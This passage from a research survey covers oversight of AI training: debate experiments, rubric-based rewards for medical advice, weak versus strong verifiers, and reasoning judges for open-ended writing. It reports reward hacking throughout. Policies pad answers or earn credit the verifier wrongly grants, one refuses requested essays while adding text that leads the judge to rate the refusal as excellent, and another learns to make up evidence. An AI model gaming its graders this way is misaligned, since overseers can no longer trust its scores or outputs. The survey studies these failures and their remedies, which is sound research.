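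Seeing both sides may also help the judge as much as the rebuttals do. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, describes another baseline, *double consultancy*, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer. The researchers who introduced it found that it was the strongest baseline they tried. *Confirmation bias* also mentions criticism of ordinary consultancy as a benchmark, so debate's ten-point lead over a single consultant probably overstates how much the exchange between the debaters helps.

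### Verified quotations

The quotation program is a simple formal checker, which confirms only that the quoted words are in the story. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a model defending a wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

In Wen and colleagues' study, the task-specific reward model learned from verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, whose judges saw verified quotations and, in some conditions, arguments from an opposing debater. The reward model had neither, and the model trained with it became better at making up evidence.

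Debate had also failed in some earlier tests on QuALITY. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that short debates between people in 2022 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debates between skilled people helped but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not, which suggests that an opponent is useful only if it can find the evidence and present it well.

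### When the judge lacks knowledge instead of text

Hiding a story from a judge creates an artificial gap in knowledge, which the advocates can fill by quoting a few sentences. Quotations aren't enough if the judge doesn't understand the subject, such as organic chemistry. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compared debate, consultancy and unaided judgement on nine tasks. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and nothing in the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all the judges were models.

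Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but judges who answered without help were much harder to beat. The results for the text tasks were:

| Judge | Hidden article: debate against no help | Nothing hidden: debate against no help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

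Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters had no knowledge that it lacked. The two judges between them in strength are the best test of a weaker model overseeing a stronger one, and they gained little or nothing from debate. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images.

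Even where debate helped, every judge did better when it read the article itself, so a debate is a poor substitute for a document the judge can read. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and less consistently than in Khan and colleagues' study. Increasing the number of rounds from one to three had no significant effect.

### When the model chooses its own side

According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The main difference is that a chatbot argues for the answer it would have given anyway, rather than one it was assigned, and it is usually right more than half the time.

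Kenton and colleagues examined this case by selecting the transcripts in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Its choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. The judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy depended on whether it was right.

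A judge that accepted every answer would be 88% accurate on the first group of questions but useless for training, because it would reward the model's wrong answers as much as its right ones.

With an opponent, the judges were much better at noticing the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at recognizing its right ones. Because the model is usually right, this can lower their overall accuracy. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant than with the debate. Someone who only wants the most right answers now might therefore leave out the opponent, but finding errors matters more when training a model.

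### Human judges and newer debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested no human judges, and the debaters in both 2024 studies are now several generations old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent study. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and there was no hidden text.

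Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or consulted a single model, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Arrangement | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
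| Weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The results favour debate, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the 95% interval for the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% runs from roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and the final difference between the groups could be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if people had only lost faith in their first answers and guessed. Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data don't support the claim.

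The gap between 57.6% here and 88% in Khan and colleagues' study is hard to interpret because the judges, questions and debaters all differed. It is at least consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helps most when the debaters can quote evidence the judge hasn't seen.

Debate had mixed effects on newer model judges. When the researchers didn't give them a mistaken belief to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Adding more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When similar judges deliberated as a panel, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

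Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. At a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger.

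## Medical and scientific advice: training against a rubric that a model grades

Advice is harder to grade than the questions in the debate experiments, which each had one right answer that the judge only had to pick. A patient who asks about a missed tablet needs an instruction, a reason for it and perhaps a warning, and two good replies may have little wording in common. To train a model on questions like this, developers often write a separate rubric for each one. A verifier checks the answer against the rubric, and the reward is the fraction of the rubric's total weight that the verifier credits.

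### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the formula that allows for criteria describing mistakes:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Every weight counts as a positive number here, including those of the undesirable criteria.

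Suppose a patient writes, "I forgot yesterday's warfarin tablet. What should I do?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and too much of it can cause serious bleeding. A rubric for this question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time | 5 |
| Explains that a double dose raises the risk of bleeding | 3 |
| Tells the patient to inform the clinic that monitors their warfarin | 2 |
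| Recommends a double dose | −8 |

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes the last criterion from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The other three are illustrative.

Suppose one answer tells the patient to skip the tablet, take the next one as usual and let the clinic know, but doesn't explain why a double dose is dangerous. It gets 5 + 2 points for the criteria it meets and 8 for the mistake it avoids, so its reward is 15/18, or 0.83. A second answer recommends a double dose and tells the patient to inform the clinic, so its reward is 2/18, or 0.11.

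HealthBench's own score subtracts points for mistakes and divides the result by the total positive points available, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*. On that scale, the two answers score 7/10 and −6/10.

Suppose the better answer also says that the patient can safely take ibuprofen for a headache. This is dangerous advice because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone on warfarin. No criterion mentions ibuprofen, so the reward stays at 0.83 even if the verifier applies the rubric perfectly. This is a *rubric failure*. It needs a different remedy from a *verifier failure*, in which the rubric includes the right criterion but the verifier credits an answer that doesn't meet it.

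### Evidence that rubric rewards work

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. An OpenAI model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. In each round, Qwen wrote 16 answers to a question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

The team compared this with training on ratings from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains, not percentage points. The GPQA gain is modest but more convincing, because GPQA answers can be checked against an answer key.

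In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of 10, without using the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights gave them more control but could be brittle.

A further experiment used some HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. It varied what the judge could see during training:

| What the judge had besides the answer | HealthBench score |
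|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric that a model wrote unaided helped about as much as a reference answer. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference answer, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added about 4 points, and these rubrics did at least as well as rubrics written by people. The approach can therefore be used on a large scale without paying people to write rubrics.

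GPT-4o-mini also scored the team's policies in the HealthBench tests, so these gains have the same weakness as RLAC's FActScore results. The GPQA result doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only questions with an answer key.

### How closely a model grader agrees with physicians

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. The standard grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians also graded many answers so that researchers could compare their verdicts with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these physician verdicts and found that physicians grading the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time.

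The physicians had marked criteria as met in 77% of their verdicts, so a grader that approved everything would agree with them 77% of the time. *Macro-F1* corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and such a grader would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 random examples, it scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

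GPT-4.1 thus agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would. This is good for an automatic grader, but physicians often disagree with each other, so the standard is lower than it sounds. In Hisada and colleagues' adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51).

The physicians' verdicts also cover only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. HealthBench has tens of thousands of others, many of which require a specific fact, and the grader could be better or worse at judging those.

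Borgohain and Mariathas found that a physician's general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that most of the disagreement depended on the individual case. A policy could presumably gain little in training from such scattered disagreements, but it could learn to exploit any mistake that a model grader makes consistently. The agreement figures come from a static test, so we can't tell from them how often that happens.

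### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, tested this experimentally. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with the same settings, once for each combination of verifier (weak or strong) and subject (medicine or science). The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, as verifiers in this kind of training often are. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI.

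A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect the reward. If the verifier's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the difference can't come from the rubric, since both used it.

The team first compared the verifiers with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of each. In a related test, the panel gave the untrained model credit for about 29% of the medical rubrics' weight. This would put Youden's index (J) at roughly 0.6 for the weak verifier and 0.8 for the strong one. Both values are well above zero, so in Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, training would improve the answers if the verifiers'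 error rates stayed fixed.

To see whether they did, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy on 300 new questions every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the verifier had not credited at the previous test but credited now, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits criteria with a total weight of 100 and the panel unanimously rejects those that make up 39 of that total, the rate is 39%. Criteria on which the panel splits don't count as rejected, so the estimate is conservative.

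| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for things no panel member thought the answers had earned. When the team repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 points.

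These rates don't directly measure how much of the policy's learning was fake. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a verifier would newly credit some criteria even if the policy had learned nothing, and some of those credits would be mistakes. The rate could also rise partly because real improvements had run out. The panel's scores are easier to interpret. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. So the policy did improve by the rubrics' standard, but the weak verifier's score didn't show when that improvement stopped.

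HealthBench shows a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on the same 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained (a quarter, according to the paper's text). The other policy levelled off after step 350. The decline is small, and each column comes from a single training run, but it matches what the panel found.

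### How an answer earns credit it doesn't deserve

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had one model describe why each mistake happened and another sort the descriptions into three types. The descriptions are abstract, but the warfarin rubric can illustrate each type:

- Partly met criteria made up 36.0% of the cases. An answer might say to skip the missed tablet but not when to take the next one, and still earn all 5 points.
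- In 34.6% of cases, the verifier credited something the answer never stated. If an answer says only "never take a double dose", the verifier might credit it with explaining the risk of bleeding, because a knowledgeable reader would infer it.
- In the other 29.4%, the verifier matched the topic instead of the claim. A remark that people on warfarin need regular blood tests might count as telling the patient to inform the clinic.

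An answer could combine all three: "Skip the missed tablet, never take a double dose, and remember that regular blood tests are important." A verifier that made all three mistakes would give this answer a perfect reward of 1. A strict verifier would give it 8/18, or 0.44, solely for not recommending a double dose.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Partial credit was common even though the grading instructions required the verifier to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones might help. Physicians who reviewed Hisada and colleagues' rubrics requested this, among other changes.

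### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Paying for a stronger verifier could solve most of the problem if verifier failure were the only cause. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy they had trained on medical questions with the strong verifier and compared it with the original model on 500 questions. The same three frontier models judged both sets of answers, once with the rubric and once without.

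With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
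| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. GPT-5.4's overall ratings fell less with the better verifier than with the weaker one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But in every run, the judges preferred the original model when they didn't have the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward what an answer includes. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for content or features that an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear language. Only 8.6% was for avoiding mistakes or other unwanted content. Someone who can list the facts that belong in a good answer still can't list every way in which an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

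The rubrics give little weight to correctness. Each has about 26 criteria, so the average criterion carries 3.9% of the weight, while all the criteria that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct carry 3.6% together. Mentioning one more item on the list therefore earns about as much as meeting every correctness criterion. The policy responded to this incentive, and the share of available weight it earned for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it earned for avoiding things fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

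### Did the answers really become less accurate?

The judges' scale for factual correctness is based on the number of incorrect claims. A 5 means one or two, and a 3 means three or four. An answer with three times as many claims will therefore usually get a lower rating, even if the same share of them is wrong.

The training seems largely to have made the model say more, rather than made each statement less reliable. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). A patient may still be worse off, since one false sentence about ibuprofen can do harm however many true ones surround it.

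The instructions for the rubric-free judges may also have contributed to the result. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a figure below 78.4%. No physicians compared the answers.

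The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Among the questions that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the original model won 57% when judged without it, compared with 82% in the main test. According to the paper, HealthBench has more balanced rubrics, with 76.1% of the weight for including things. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the rubric-free judges didn't see them, so their ratings must have held up better for some other reason, perhaps the questions themselves.

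The same policy's HealthBench score rose by about half during training. A benchmark built from rubrics can reveal that a policy has learned to fool its verifier, as it did in the weak medical run. It is much less likely to reveal that a policy pads its answers, because the benchmark itself mostly rewards answers for what they include. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported may therefore overstate how much their policy's answers improved, even apart from their choice of grader.

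A rubric can also contain criteria that are wrong for a particular patient. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics with a version that physicians adapted for Japan, where the emergency number, available medicines and guidelines differ. On the criteria the physicians changed, the grader's verdict differed between the two versions 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when it repeated the same grading. A verifier that applied the translated rubric faithfully would sometimes penalise advice that is good for patients in Japan.

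### How much to trust the panel

The exploitation rates depend on the panel's verdicts being correct, but its members are language models too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and a similar number from scientists. On the medical criteria, macro-F1 (out of 100) was 79.7 to 80.9 for the three panel members, 80.2 for the strong verifier and 76.3 for the weak one.

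The strong verifier therefore matched human experts as closely as the panel did. When it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, the panel may sometimes have been wrong, so panel errors could account for part of the strong verifier's 15% to 21% exploitation rate. Requiring all three models to agree helps only if they make different mistakes, and the frontier judges in Kohli's study often made the same ones.

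The weak verifier was only about four points behind on this test, yet training against it went much worse. The test used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which hadn't been trained against any of these graders. A developer choosing a verifier by such scores might well have judged the cheaper one good enough.

The result for the weak verifier has some independent support. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a different family of small models, Qwen3, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the answers. On medical questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter model kept rising, while the score Claude gave it peaked around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

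The evidence about rubric failure is more limited. It comes from one training run per setting on a model with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may pad their answers less. The link with the rubrics' 90.2% weighting is a correlation. To test whether it is causal, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training the same model on rubrics that give correctness more weight and checking whether the rubric-free judges' preference changes.

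### Stopping before the score stops meaning anything

A policy trained against a weak verifier improves for a while before it gets worse, so a developer could avoid the decline by stopping training at the right time. The verifier's score doesn't show when that is, and running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal, the *self-internalization gap*, that needs neither.

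They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers that meet the criteria. They then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers when given the rubric with the probability it assigns when given only the question. Early in training, the probability is much lower without the rubric, because the policy wouldn't include the same points on its own. The gap narrows as the policy learns what good answers contain. When the gap stops narrowing, training is no longer teaching the policy to write such answers, even if the verifier's score is still rising.

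In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. But using the gap to decide when to stop training improved the panel's score only slightly. With the weak medical verifier, stopping at the gap's best point gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the highest, while stopping at the verifier's highest score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

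The gap also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric failure. Under the strong verifier, the finished model lost 78.4% of comparisons made without the rubric, yet the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues try to make the verifier harder to exploit. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well organized". A policy that learns to satisfy that criterion by opening with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the points on every question at every training step. Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so the trick earns points only some of the time. It removes the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question, which keeps their scores comparable.

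The method leaves the average direction of training unchanged and adds noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. If each criterion has a chance f of removal, the variance of an answer's lead over the average of its group is

f × (1 − f) × sum of the squares of each criterion's contribution to the lead

Suppose an answer leads by 6 points and f is 0.5. After dropout its average lead is 3 points, however the 6 points are spread across criteria. If they all come from one criterion, the lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3. If they come from six criteria worth a point each, the standard deviation is about 1.2. Broad improvements therefore give the policy a steadier signal than a single trick does. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

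They tested the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers with the full rubrics:

| Subject and dropout | Best score | Average score late in training | Criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
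| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout of rubric criteria helped late in training, particularly in science, and added almost no overhead. Smaller models also benefited in most settings, by up to 5 points. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

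Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak to the end of the 600-step run. Training without dropout and keeping the best version would have given a developer a model that scored 67.5, far above the late average of either dropout run. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

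A refinement called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight, leaving at least one to reward the trick the rest of the time. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout raised scores further at every model size in both subjects.

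A method called POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. On medical questions it scored 27.0 late in training, while ordinary rubric training with no remedy scored 28.2, possibly because the criteria a policy is learning to exploit are also the ones that separate its answers.

Claude's scores in these tests all depend on the rubrics. They are good evidence that dropout reduces verifier failure, but they can't show whether it helps with anything the rubrics leave out.

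### Better rubrics

Adding criteria that penalise mistakes to a rubric made no difference in the one direct test. Gunjal and colleagues removed every such "pitfall" criterion from their rubrics, and the model trained without them scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as the model trained with them. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make, so its pitfall criteria are too vague or irrelevant to matter. The test may also have missed a real benefit, because HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include.

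Physicians may be better at predicting mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues ran more than 3,600 HealthBench questions through Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews that appeared. Where physicians had written a rubric criterion to catch a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim. Criteria like these can catch errors that models make in practice, but only those someone anticipated.

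Another way to find mistakes worth penalising is to wait until the policy makes them. RIFL, a method Yang and colleagues describe, adds fixed criteria that penalise known tricks. Its developers had noticed policies writing long evaluations of their own answers to get the verifier to approve them. Writing the criteria takes extra work, and a fixed set will miss any trick the policy learns later.

Some researchers therefore revise the rubrics during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several such systems. One, EvoLM, takes pairs of better and worse answers from the policy's own output and favours rubrics that lead a fixed judge to score the better one higher. In principle, this could address rubric failure. If the policy starts padding its answers, a padded answer will lose to a concise one, and a new criterion can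 penalise the padding.

That works only if the person or model comparing the answers can identify the padded one as worse. Shan and Shao warn that feedback loops can arise when the rubric and the policy change together, and that criteria can drift from their original purpose. If the model that picks the better answer favours long lists of facts, revising the rubric will reinforce the padding. A developer would still need some outside check, such as physicians comparing a sample of the answers without the rubric.

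## Open-ended writing: a reasoning model as the judge in training

A request for a short story or a personal essay usually comes without even a rubric. To train a model on such requests, a developer can ask a judge for one overall score and use it as the whole reward. Many newer judges reason in writing before scoring, which earlier studies found makes them more accurate in static tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges also train better models.

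### One model as the standard

Nobody can look up the true quality of an essay, so the team, from Meta and Yale, treated the scores of one capable model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues had used the same model as their strong verifier.

1. GPT-OSS-120B reasons about an answer and scores it from 0 to 9. It did this for about 164,000 training examples, using answers from a range of other models.
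2. Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learn to reproduce the scores. The *non-reasoning judges* learn to give a score immediately. The *reasoning judges* first learn to imitate the standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practise with reinforcement learning, where the reward for a valid score is 1 − (judge's score − standard's score)² / 81.
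3. Each judge supplies the reward for training small policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on about 117,000 other requests.
4. GPT-OSS-120B scores the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests at different stages of training. These scores don't affect the reward.

If the judge's score rises while the standard's score falls, the policy has learned to exploit the judge. The design has no similar way to detect a policy that learns to exploit the standard.

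### Similar agreement, very different policies

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the standard on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The fine-tuned reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. A developer who saw only these figures would have little reason to use the extra computation that reasoning requires.

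In training, nearly every policy eventually got close to full marks from its own judge. But under the non-reasoning judges, the standard's scores rose for a while and then fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the standard's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

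The team also varied how the judges learned and what they saw:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the standard | Standard's score for the policy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the standard | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the standard's examples | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the standard's examples | 86.0 | Low |
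| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard | 89.3 | High |

A developer could not use agreement to decide which kind of judge to use. The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that scored badly, and two others with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. Agreement was a better guide within one family of judges. When an 8B judge copied shortened reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, its agreement fell to 79.9 and its policies deteriorated more.

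### Top marks for not writing the essay

Scores rose under the reasoning judges as the policies learned to decline the user's request and add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as an excellent answer. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B did this in all 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected.

The researchers had seen similar behaviour in preliminary runs and had already written rules against it into the judge's instructions. They then rewrote the instructions to target this exact pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

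The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other part, a set of hard prompts. Policies trained from two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

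In a smaller experiment, the judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. Training took about six times as long, and the resulting Llama policy also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

These outputs are unlikely to mislead a person who wanted an essay. The Llama policy misled only other models, unlike the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained, which misled people with evidence that looked relevant. An error can therefore convince a critic without resembling good work, and a developer who reads some of the outputs has a good chance of noticing such an error.

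Liu and colleagues conclude that judges need detailed supervision of their reasoning, because only the judges that copied the standard's reasoning produced high-scoring policies. That is true if the goal is a high score from the standard. A less flattering explanation for the result is that a judge that copies the standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy trained against the copy learns to produce outputs that the standard also overrates. The other judges had different weaknesses, so policies that learned to exploit them scored poorly with the standard. We would need human ratings of the policies from before step 700 to tell whether their writing had improved at all before they learned to exploit the standard's weaknesses.

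In the medical study, Mahmoud and colleagues saw no upward trend in exploitation when GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, but they reported results only up to step 450. Exploitation could still rise in a longer run, although steps in the two studies aren't equivalent and a rubric may leave less room for this kind of trick.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and a newer judge may well reject these particular outputs. But a policy trained against that judge could find others that it accepts.

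### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

The static agreement figures weight each disagreement by its size, but training gives more weight to errors the policy can repeat. Gupta and Joshi organise their survey around this distinction.

An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or answer. Take a critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (Youden's index J = 0.6). If half the answers in a group are right, the average reward is 0.6. A right answer earns 0.3 more than that on average, and a wrong one 0.3 less. With a perfect critic, the differences would be 0.5 in each direction. In general, if p is the share of right answers, then

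average lead of a right answer over its group = (1 − p) × J

As long as J is positive, random errors therefore only weaken the signal, leaving its strength proportional to J. Some training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes its strength again.

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the answer or question, such as a format or a keyword. A systematic false acceptance is *exploitable* if the policy can produce the property often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an example of each kind of error:

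| Kind of error | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Systematic, exploitable | Made an arithmetic verifier accept any answer containing the word "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% |
| Systematic, not exploitable | Replaced 10% of the answers in a mathematics key with the model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lower on average across five benchmarks |

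The drop in the last row grew to 9.8 points when Zhu and Kang replaced the whole key. The policy had no control over which questions had a wrong key, so it couldn't shift towards them.

All three examples come from mathematics, but the survey's results from code are similar. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, the model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With J reduced to 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. In another study, weak tests accepted wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed.

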